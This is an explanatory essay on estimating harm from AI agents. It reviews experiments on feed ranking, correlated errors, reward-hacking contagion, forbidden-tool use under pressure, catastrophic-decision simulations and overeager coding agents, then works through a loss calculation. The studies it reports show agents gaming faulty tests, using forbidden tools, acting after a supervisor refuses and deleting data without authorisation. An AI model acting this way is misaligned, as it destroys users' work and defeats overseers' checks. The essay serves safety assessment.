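This is a good reply to the claim that the recommender itself must be intelligent. It is less convincing about the size of the harm, because paying people to look for irresistible content doesn't guarantee that they will find any. The databases an AI agent could delete already exist, as do the commands for deleting them, but nobody has shown that an irresistible post is possible. Estimates of the harm therefore have to come from measurements of real content.

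### What experiments on feeds have found

The most direct test used a program that did little more than add up points. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025) asked 1,534 people in the United States to choose from lists of ten news articles about the same event. In one version, each click gave an article one point, and everyone saw the same ranking. In the other, an article got 101 points if the reader also said they would like or share it, and left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers each saw a ranking based only on their own group's choices.

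Left- and right-leaning readers clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20 per cent more often with the second version. Readers with extreme views were more likely to like or share what they clicked on, so their choices rose to the top of the list, where more moderate readers on the same side saw them. The program had no model of persuasion, and people supplied both the articles and the preferences. But D'Ignazi and colleagues measured clicks in an artificial setting, not lasting changes in opinion.

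Evidence also suggests that engagement is a poor measure of what people want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for 806 users with the latest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm showed more angry posts and more hostility to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected.

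Three field experiments then measured the effects of changing people's real feeds: *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), and *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

| Experiment | People and duration | Change to the feed | Result |
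|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 users of X, one week | More or fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes | Feelings towards the other party 2.5 degrees colder with more, 2.1 warmer with fewer, on a 100-degree scale |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 users of X, seven weeks | X's algorithm switched on or off | Switching it on moved political opinions by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction; switching it off had no comparable effect |
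| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X, six months | Five rankings designed to improve political discussion | Gap between feelings towards the two parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

These effects are real but small. Piccardi and colleagues found changes in anger and sadness while people were reading, but not in the survey afterwards. Neither of the other two experiments showed a significant effect on wellbeing. The new rankings Stray and colleagues tested cut daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but raised use of X by 0.32 minutes. The 2 minutes in the invented example is more than five times the largest of these changes. Even so, 0.32 minutes a day for 50 million people comes to about 30 person-years a day, so anyone multiplying a small effect should first establish whether it is harmful.

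Small effects are also hard for outsiders to detect. Stray and colleagues found that their rankings reduced an index of political hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 21,500 people in each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They needed fewer people partly because they surveyed them before and after the change. A large platform can run a test of that size fairly easily, but most of its customers and critics can't.

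The field experiments can't test DialecticEel's reply to Dagon, because changing the feeds of a few thousand people gives writers almost no reason to write different posts. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform changes its ranking, partly because writers would respond. That seems plausible, but their experiment couldn't measure it.

The formula also misses effects that may persist after exposure stops. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched to X's algorithm began following conservative activists it had shown them, and that users who switched it off kept following such accounts.

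Together, the experiments support the claim that a crude objective can change what many people read and, slightly, what they think, but they don't show severe harm. Sophisticated systems produce the feeds of Facebook and X, so only the experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues tests a program that is simple in DialecticEel's sense.

### Many copies of one AI agent

An AI agent can also do a lot of harm in total because a company runs many copies of it. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a 1 per cent chance of doing something harmful on a given day. On average, 10 copies will do so each day, whether or not their errors are correlated. If the copies err independently, more than 20 will do harm on fewer than one day in 500. If they always err together, all 1,000 will do harm on an average of one day in 100, and none will on the other days.

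Most real cases probably lie somewhere between these extremes. With *n* copies, a probability *p* of harm from each, and a correlation *ρ* between any two of them, the variance of the daily number is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

With these figures, the standard deviation is about 3 if the copies are independent, but about 32 if the correlation is only 0.1. A firm that can correct ten errors every day may be unable to correct several hundred at once.

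Correlated errors also make copies less effective at checking one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that several AI agents built on the same model can fail together on the same inputs. If three reviewers each miss a tenth of all errors, one error in a thousand gets past all three when they are independent, but one in ten does when they are copies that miss the same errors.

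Buying models from different companies may help less than a customer expects. Research cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Those figures probably exaggerate the problem. The paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors.

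Each company may still have good reasons to choose the same model as everyone else. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes how Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. Stein cautions that the structural risks of deploying AI agents on a large scale are still mostly theoretical.

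### When AI agents copy one another's cheating

Copies that share a workspace can influence one another as well as make the same mistakes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents based on six frontier models. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each AI agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task as specified. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Agents that cheated typically made their code return the wrong answer the test expected.

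Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent when the record showed it as accepted.

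Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may behave differently, since Vaid notes that another team found an earlier one, Opus 4.7, copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Vaid also built networks of 256 AI agents, each able to see six neighbours' previous work. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. None of the work was labelled. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On the first problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later.

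Copying can't explain all of this. Eleven per cent of the 191 agents that weren't planted is about 21, but at most six of them could see the planted cheater's work. In Vaid's follow-up experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated when they saw that six honest teammates had failed the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty. Some of the apparent contagion may come from similar agents reacting in the same way to the same discouraging evidence.

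On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule, so using the first problem to estimate *m* in the cascade formula would have given a badly wrong value for the second. In a separate experiment, however, cheating did carry over to new problems. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

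Vaid counted cheats but did not measure the damage they did. A cheat that a hidden test catches before release may waste a few minutes of a company's time, while the same cheat in a payroll program could produce wrong payments every month. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results show that cheating can spread quickly under these conditions, but not how often it starts in ordinary work or how much damage it does.

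Evidence from outside such experiments is limited. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes unwanted behaviour that seemed to spread through a group of AI agents, but the agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

A weak AI agent can also influence stronger ones. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that agents based on small models with publicly downloadable weights induced reward hacking in stronger commercial models. An assessor who counts only the harm done by copies of the weak agent could therefore underestimate the total harm, because stronger agents that read its work may repeat the cheat.

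## Testing what AI agents do when a harmful action is available

Once an assessor has listed the actions that could do serious damage, individually or cumulatively, it helps to know how often the AI agent would take them. A tester can build a simulated setting, give the agent an ordinary task, make one of the harmful actions available, and run the task many times. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent takes the action.

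A test of ability can't measure how often an agent will take a harmful action. Of two agents equally able to empty a database, one may do so once in ten runs and the other once in a million.

### How a test works

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) makes the harmful action easy, so that it measures how often an agent takes the action rather than whether it can. In each of the 979 scenarios, the agent has a safe tool and a forbidden one, and is told that either would complete the task. The instructions name the forbidden tool and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool then returns an error every time, while up to twelve messages put the agent under growing pressure, for example about a deadline or lost revenue. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses the forbidden tool at any point.

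Across 12 models, the forbidden tool was used in an average of 18.6 per cent of scenarios without pressure and 46.9 per cent with it. OpenAI's o3 rose from 2.2 to 10.5 per cent, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 3.7 to 77.8 per cent, so two models that looked about equally safe without pressure behaved very differently under it. When Sehwag and colleagues asked directly, the models answered more than 99 per cent of the time that the forbidden tool was not allowed, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain these results. Some models seemed to rely heavily on the tool's name. OpenAI's o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 15.8 per cent of scenarios when its name sounded harmful and 59.3 per cent when it sounded harmless, although the warning was the same in both cases.

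A high rate of harm doesn't show what caused it, so a good test also needs a control. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents as offline simulations. Each simulation has a control version that removes only the hazard blamed in the report. In one pair, the agent's software tests use the live site's database in the hazardous version and a temporary database in the control. Agents based on five current models made the reported mistake in 18 to 33 per cent of runs with the hazard and in at most 1 per cent without it.

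Wang and colleagues also tried adding a warning that named the hazard and its consequence. This reduced harm for all five models, to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left most of the harm in place. Much of the harm was probably due to mistakes, since the agents behaved differently once they had the missing information. The agents in Sehwag's study had a clear warning from the start and often went ahead anyway, which is closer to misalignment in the broad sense.

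### Simulations of catastrophic decisions

In *Nuclear Deployed!*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave simulated AI agents authority over catastrophic decisions. Across four scenarios, the agent acted for either a country at war or a biology laboratory, and its goal was either to gain something, such as scientific recognition, or to prevent something bad, such as an invasion. The agent chose from a fixed list of actions, exactly one of which was catastrophic, such as a nuclear strike. It could ask a supervisor for permission, which the supervisor always refused, but in the main experiment it didn't have to ask. Another model described the result of each action, and the researchers set it to report a bad outcome three times out of four.

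They ran 12 models 100 times in each scenario, for up to 30 rounds per run. This made 4,800 runs, and a follow-up testing whether the agents were honest about what they had done brought the total to 14,400. Most models took the catastrophic action, at rates from 13 to 99 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never took it in the war scenarios. About 72 per cent of the catastrophic decisions came within the first ten rounds.

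Better reasoning did not reliably make models less likely to take the catastrophic action. Among ordinary models, those with higher scores on a separate reasoning test took it less often. But the models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, took it unusually often despite their strong reasoning. Better reasoners were also more likely to go ahead after the supervisor had refused. Only four of the 12 models were of the long-reasoning type, so the evidence about such models is fairly thin, but an assessor still can't assume that a better reasoner will be more careful.

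In follow-up tests, GPT-4o took catastrophic actions considerably less often when it had the option to stop making decisions, but it still took them frequently. Telling it to get permission first reduced them much more. It then took the catastrophic action at most ten times in 1,000 runs of each scenario, whether the supervisor refused or gave no clear answer.

All 12 models are old by late-2026 standards, and most would now count as weak, but choosing an item from a list takes almost no skill.

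### Whether weaker models do more harm

A weaker model makes more errors, which could increase harm, but it also gets stuck more often, which could prevent it. These effects are easier to compare if the chance of harm on a task is split into parts:

chance of harm = chance of reaching the risky point × chance of acting unsafely there × chance of completing the unsafe action.

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) collected evidence on all three by giving seven models 356 tasks in a sealed environment with working tools, including a browser, a file system and a command line. In some tasks, a simulated user or colleague had bad intentions. An AI judge decided whether the agent reached the risky point and, if so, whether it acted or tried to act unsafely. A program separately checked whether the agent left behind an unsafe change, such as a deleted file.

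| Model | Stopped before the risky point | Acted or tried to act unsafely, of those that reached it | Left an unsafe change, of those that reached it | Left an unsafe change, of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49% | 63% | 33% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 46% | 62% | 32% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 66% | 33% | 18% |
| o3-mini | 43% | 73% | 32% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40% | 51% | 33% | 20% |
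| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% | 49% | 49% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 35% | 53% | 52% | 34% |

The last column multiplies the share of tasks that reached the risky point by the share of those that ended in an unsafe change. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the most capable models in the group, were less likely than most others to act unsafely when they had the chance. But they left unsafe changes in more tasks because they got further and finished more of what they started.

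The figures are rough. Human raters checked 100 of GPT-4o's runs and judged that 21 per cent had stopped early, while the AI judge's figure was 42 per cent. They also found unsafe behaviour in 72 per cent of the runs, twice the AI judge's figure. The program also can't detect some kinds of harm, such as abusive messages. Weaker models may therefore have done more damage than the last column shows.

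Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, found a similar gap between attempting a harmful action and completing it. They tested nine models on 90 computer tasks that invite a harmful action. In one, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts, and an agent that runs one without reading it can delete everything. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, set out to take the harmful action in 84 and 89 per cent of tasks, about as often as GPT-4.1 at 84 per cent. But they completed it in only 21 and 18 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4 had the fewest harmful intentions but still completed the harmful action in 39 per cent of tasks.

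Those agents had to work through a desktop with a mouse and keyboard, often over many steps. An agent's weakness limits harm much less when the harmful action takes a single tool call. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) tested small models on office tasks such as managing a calendar and a mailbox. Before extra training, their main model completed only 53 per cent of the tasks. It still deleted things or sent messages without asking 94 times, although its instructions told it to confirm anything irreversible. The user may have wanted many of those actions, so this isn't a count of harms, but it shows that a model can fail at many of its tasks and still readily delete things without asking.

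Haste may be part of the problem. *MANTRA* (2026) ran six models on 285 tasks, five times each, and found that weaker models tended to change data before reading any. Research that Kovalenko and Redchych cited found a related fault in frontier agents, which repeated an action in 56 to 74 per cent of cases where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. If the action is a payment, the supplier may get the money twice.

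*LPS-Bench* (2026) excluded failed runs and found that stronger models were generally safer in the rest, which fits the idea that ability improves judgement at the risky point in a task. *PropensityBench* gives this idea less support. The smaller version of Llama 3.1 used the forbidden tool more often than the larger one, at 38 per cent versus 12 per cent without pressure and 67 per cent versus 55 per cent with it. But across all 12 models, general ability was only weakly correlated with the rate under pressure, at about 0.10, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the correlation was positive or negative. With so few models, a correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.6.

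Weaker models probably act unsafely at least as often when they get the chance, but also fail to finish more often. These failures offer some protection, but it can disappear without any change to the model. In *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) tested six models in 7,224 trials with mock email, calendar, document and chat services. In one agent program, without guidance on how to use the services, the models completed 0 to 8 per cent of ordinary tasks and took unsafe actions in 0 to 4 per cent of the safety trials. With guidance, they completed 39 to 63 per cent of ordinary tasks and took unsafe actions in 7 to 23 per cent of the safety trials.

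Li and colleagues call the models in the first condition "safe because unable". A company could easily remove that safety by giving its agent a manual. With the manual, the least successful model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the most successful, Claude Opus 4.6, both acted unsafely in 23 per cent of safety trials. The margins of error are wide (11 to 35 per cent and 8 to 40 per cent), so the two models' true rates could differ, but there is no sign that the weaker model was safer.

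### Effects of the product and its training

The same model can behave very differently in different products. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded about 7,500 runs of four coding products on harmless requests and counted how often the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder that held the only copy of some important passwords, and three of the four products deleted the passwords. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1 to 27.7 per cent of runs, depending on the product. Across models, OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of runs, while the other three products ranged from 5.4 to 27.7 per cent. An assessor should therefore test the product with the settings that the company will use.

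Training aimed at a particular harm seems to help too. OpenAI noticed that its Codex coding models were more likely to try to destroy data when they came across edits a user had made during the work. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. thezvi reports in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that successive models avoided destructive actions in 66, 76 and then 88 per cent of tests. The models also differed in other ways, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the improvement came from this training, and a 12 per cent failure rate is still high when a failure can erase a day's work.

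### How far a simulated result carries over

Testers design these scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, and in PropensityBench the safe tool never works, so these rates don't measure how often an AI agent does harm in ordinary use. They are more useful for comparing products or for finding out which conditions make an agent dangerous.

Small choices by the tester can also hide the problem. Claude Code never overstepped when Qu and colleagues stated in the prompt what it was allowed to touch, but it overstepped in 17.1 per cent of runs when they removed that statement from the same scenarios. Most users don't write out such limits, so a tester who does will probably underestimate how often the agent oversteps in ordinary use.

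A model may also notice that it is in a test. It might then behave better than usual, or take less care because it concludes that nothing is real. Some details of a simulation affect behaviour even if the model doesn't draw that conclusion. In ClawsBench, a mock service displayed a warning that authentication was disabled, and GPT-5.4 refused to continue in 39 runs. When GPT-5.4 saw the same warning in a different product, it continued. Its unsafe rate of 7 per cent, the lowest of the six models, is partly due to those refusals.

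Simulated tools have no real effects, so no customer complains and no other system fails. A test can show that an agent sent a wrong payment, but not whether the bank would have stopped it. The rate of harmful actions in a test covers only what the agent does, and the assessor has to estimate the size of the loss separately.

### What a clean result means

An AI agent that never takes the harmful action in a test may still take it occasionally, because a rare action may not show up unless the test has many runs. If an agent takes the action once in 1,000 runs on average, the chance of seeing it in a test of 300 runs is only about 26 per cent.

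A simple rule gives an upper limit. If the agent takes the action with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no such action in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95 per cent bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For *n* = 300, the bound is 3/300, or about 1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, all 300 runs would be clean less than 5 per cent of the time. The true rate could be far lower, but 300 runs can't show that. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs.

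Many published tests are much too small for this. Wang and colleagues, who use a slightly more cautious formula, give an upper bound of about 20 per cent after 15 clean runs and 11 per cent after 30. Even a large test covers only the situation the tester built. When GPT-4o needed permission, it took no catastrophic action in 1,000 runs of the war scenario where the goal was to gain power, which gives an upper bound of 0.3 per cent. When the goal was to resist an invasion, it took catastrophic action up to ten times in 1,000 runs.

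The runs also have to be independent, and repeats of one scenario often aren't. If a tester runs ten scenarios 30 times each, and the agent does nearly the same thing each time it sees a given scenario, the test contains about ten independent observations instead of 300. The bound is then about 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent. A tester with a fixed budget will therefore usually learn more from new scenarios than from more repeats. After a model update or the addition of a tool, the tester has to restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

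## Estimating the loss, with a worked example

Tests can show how often an AI agent tries something harmful. The annual loss also depends on how much a firm uses the agent, what it can access, how often safeguards stop harmful attempts, and how much damage a failure does. An assessor who doesn't have those figures yet can start by estimating how bad the worst outcome could be.

### A cap and seven scores

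Williams and Yampolskiy published an early method for estimating the loss in 2021. The assessor lists the AI's "targets", the things its outputs can affect. In a chemical plant, these might include a valve, the flow through it and the reaction downstream. For each target, the assessor estimates the most harm a hostile person could do if they controlled the AI, and uses that as the cap on the loss.

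Williams and Yampolskiy chose a human adversary because the true worst case would be absurdly unlikely or would need a superhuman AI. They expect almost all accidents to do much less harm than the cap. The cap doesn't depend on the AI's intelligence or objective, so it is useful to someone unsure of both.

Assessors can still set very different caps. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of an AI that controls cooling at a nuclear plant. One assessor says a failure would stop production for a day, because the backup cooling would work. Another assumes the backup fails too and expects to lose the reactor core. A third notices that the containment could also fail, and that a meltdown could harm millions of people. All three agree on what the AI controls, but they disagree about which barriers to count. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes an evaluation method that avoids this problem by having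 assessors judge the potential damage before they give credit for any barrier, though the method has not yet been empirically validated.

The assessor then scores the target. In this table, the disagreements are invented illustrations:

| Score | What it is for | How two assessors could disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Time delay (seconds, minutes, hours or longer) | Whether people have time to step in | One counts the seconds until the data are gone, the other the hours until a customer needs them |
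| Observability (0 to 5) | Whether anyone can see trouble developing | One gives credit for a complete log, the other only for a log that staff can understand |
| Human attention (hours of monitoring a day, or time between checks) | How soon someone would notice | One uses the staff rota, the other the time staff really spend looking |
| Correctability (0 to 5) | Whether operators can manage a failure once they find it | One gives 5 because staff can switch the AI off, the other 0 because nobody can restore the data |
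| Coupling (loose, medium or tight) | How readily a failure spreads | One stops at the first connected system, the other goes further |
| Energy level (low, medium or high) | How much damage a release could do | One sees an ordinary computer, the other the money it can move |
| Knowledge gap (low, medium or high) | Whether people use the technology more widely than they understand it | One judges the database, which is old, the other the AI agent, which is new |

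The scores are combined in groups, not added into a total. Coupling and the complexity of interactions give a rating for the risk of a system accident. Energy level and knowledge gap give a rating for the damage and how far it might reach, from operators to future generations. Each result leads to advice. For example, Williams and Yampolskiy recommend extra monitoring if the delay is very short and observability or attention is poor.

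The energy score works badly for software because Williams and Yampolskiy class computers as low-energy systems. They tried the scheme on HAL 9000, the fictional computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and set the cap for its control of life support at $10 billion and four lives, but the potential damage is low on their energy table. Knight Capital's router would have got the same rating unless its knowledge gap was high. For an AI agent that works with data or money, the cap is a much better guide than the energy score.

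None of this shows how often a loss will happen. A firm could give two AI agents the same scores even if one tries to delete things every week and the other once in ten years.

### From attempts to a yearly loss

To include frequency, the assessor can multiply four figures:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × share with the hazard in reach × share of those that pass the barriers × loss per event.

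Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use a similar formula for much larger risks, such as cyberattacks. They multiply how often a sequence of events begins by the probability that it runs to the end and by the harm if it does. They don't claim that their method suits diffuse harms that build up over time, and the formula here is also only for separate events, such as deletions.

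Each share applies only to the cases left after the previous step. The second figure is the share of harmful attempts in which the hazard is in reach, which may differ from the share of all sessions in which it is. If the AI agent mostly tries to delete things while repairing a live system, live data will be in reach in a larger share of its attempts than of its sessions. The third figure is the share of the remaining attempts that get through, so it can't be estimated from a barrier's average performance on harmless requests.

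The formula counts attempts per year because a risk can look negligible per use. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same system can seem to have a low probability of harm per interaction and a much higher one per year.

The loss per event is an average, and individual losses can vary widely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of AI agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them. Among the cases where it was clear whether the user could recover, 31 per cent were easy to fix, 29 per cent took substantial effort, and 40 per cent were unrecoverable. People seldom report files they restored quickly, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower. Still, an assessor should at least estimate reversible and irreversible losses separately.

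### An invented example

Suppose a small firm runs a coding agent for 2,000 sessions a year. All the figures here are invented. In 1 session in 500, the agent tries to delete something it wasn't asked to delete, which makes 4 attempts a year. The firm's live customer data are within reach in a quarter of these, or 1 a year. Staff must confirm each deletion through an approval prompt, which stops 80 per cent of the bad ones. That leaves 0.2 events a year, or one every five years on average.

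If the firm keeps separate backups, an event costs $30,000, mostly for lost work and the time it takes to restore the data. The expected loss is 0.2 × $30,000, or $6,000 a year. If the credential that deletes the data can also delete the backups, and the agent deletes both, an event costs $1.5 million. The expected loss is then $300,000 a year.

| Situation | Events per year | Loss per event | Expected yearly loss |
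|---|---|---|---|
| Separate backups | 0.2 | $30,000 | $6,000 |
| Same credential deletes the backups | 0.2 | $1.5 million | $300,000 |
| Same credential, half as many attempts | 0.1 | $1.5 million | $150,000 |
| Same credential, staff approve everything | 1 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Separate backups, staff approve everything | 1 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

Halving the attempts halves the loss, while separating the backups cuts it by a factor of 50. To get the same reduction from better behaviour alone, the firm would need an agent that tried an unrequested deletion in only 1 session in 25,000. Showing that would take about 75,000 test runs without an attempt. The firm can check whether a credential allows backups to be deleted by looking at its permissions.

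The formula leaves out the agent's skill because a single delete command requires so little. For a harm that takes many steps, the assessor would add a factor for the share of attempts the agent completes.

The $300,000 estimate also assumes that the agent deletes the backups every time it deletes the data. If it deleted them only half the time, the expected loss would be about $153,000. That is still more than 25 times the loss with separate backups, so the firm doesn't need to know how often the agent would delete the backups before deciding what to fix.

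### When barriers fail together

The most serious error in estimates like this is to treat barriers as independent when the same cause can defeat several of them. The 80 per cent figure for the approval prompt might come from a calm week when staff read each request. If the unrequested deletions happen during urgent repairs, when hurried staff approve everything, the prompt stops none of them and the estimated loss rises from $300,000 to $1.5 million.

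The estimate can be badly wrong even if the 80 per cent figure is a correct average over all the agent's deletion attempts. A quarter of the attempts have live data in reach, and a fifth get approval. If the two are independent, a twentieth of attempts have live data in reach and get approved, which gives 0.2 events a year. But staff in a hurry may be more likely both to connect the agent to live data and to approve without reading. In the worst case, every approved attempt has live data in reach. That is a fifth of all attempts, which gives 0.8 events and a loss of $1.2 million a year. In the best case, no approved attempt has live data in reach, and the loss is zero.

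In general, if two things happen with probabilities *p* and *q*, the probability that both happen lies between

max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) and min(*p*, *q*).

Srivastava recommends using these limits, which come from the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, unless there is evidence of independence. Even a range from zero to $1.2 million is useful, because it shows that the firm needs to find out how staff handle requests during urgent repairs.

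A rare event that defeats two barriers at once can cause most of their joint failures. If each barrier fails once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. If one in every 1,000 attempts also involves something that defeats both, such as a stolen password or a power cut, they fail together about eleven times as often. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes a calculation that puts the probability of several AI safety techniques all failing together at one in ten billion, but that figure depends on the techniques failing independently. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that two AI reviewers each missed 10.5 per cent of dangerous actions, and that 5.2 per cent were missed by both. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed only 1.1 per cent.

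Engineers in older industries make the same mistake. After an explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, operators of similar sites had to estimate how often a tank might overflow. They multiplied the frequency of a starting event by the failure rates of the barriers. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven of these estimates in detail. Some treated the parts of a starting event as independent without good reason, which may have made the event seem unrealistically rare. Human error dominated several of the figures. Only one estimate tested how the answer would change under a different assumption, and that test varied a single figure.

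The Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), the British government body where Chambers and colleagues worked, later noted that one difficulty with using people as barriers is that the same operator often runs the process and serves as a safeguard against its failure. The invented firm has this problem if the programmer who starts a session in a hurry also approves the agent's requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well such approvals work, with 1,053 paid testers of its coding tool. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6 per cent of the time. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. With 13.6 per cent in place of the invented 80, the firm would expect 0.86 events a year and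 a loss of about $1.3 million.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may read more carefully when their own data are at risk. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automated check. Even so, the gap between 13.6 and 80 per cent is so large that a firm shouldn't assume the higher figure without testing its own staff.

The experiment also shows that multiplying the failure rates of the automated check and the human testers would overstate the protection the testers add as a second barrier. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands. If the testers had been equally good at catching those, they would have stopped about 16, but they stopped only 6.

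### When to judge by the cap

The firm's loss averages $300,000 a year, but no single year will match that average. If events occur independently at a rate of 0.2 a year, the chance of a year without one is about 82 per cent. In the other years, the firm loses at least $1.5 million. The chance of at least one event in five years is about 63 per cent. If the firm has $1 million in reserve, the first event could close it, leaving no later years without events to offset the loss.

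A thousand wrong payments of $300 each also cost $300,000 a year, but a firm can budget for those. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to defining risk as probability times consequence for this reason. They proposed listing what can happen, how likely it is and what would follow, then plotting the chance of exceeding each level of damage. They regarded the whole curve as the risk, including the maximum possible damage at its far end. Many people still use the average. For example, *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring and regulating AI, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a set period.

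An assessor should use the average for losses that are frequent and affordable, and for comparing the value of two safeguards. The decision should rest on the cap when a single event would ruin the firm or do permanent harm to people outside it. The cap should also get more weight when there is little evidence for the rate, because the loss from one event does not depend on the rate. Suppose the firm had tested its agent in 300 sessions and seen no unrequested deletions. The true rate could still be about 1 per cent, or 20 attempts a year, which would raise the expected loss to $1.5 million.

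Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates the total loss when rare losses are extremely large, and they would model those separately. Srivastava asks for at least one severe but plausible scenario for any serious consequence, without assigning it a probability, to test whether the organisation could withstand it. A company that supplies the same AI agent to thousands of customers needs such a scenario even if each customer's average loss is small, because one faulty update could affect them all in the same hour.

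A firm that judged everything by the cap would hardly use AI agents, since a hostile expert with a programmer's access could do great damage almost anywhere. The cap is also unrealistic for a weak AI agent when the damage would take a long and careful plan. A more useful limit is probably the largest loss that one permitted action, or a few obvious ones, could cause. In the invented firm, this is $1.5 million if the credential covers the backups and $30,000 if it doesn't. Separating the backups lowers both this limit and the average loss, while halving the number of attempts lowers only the average.

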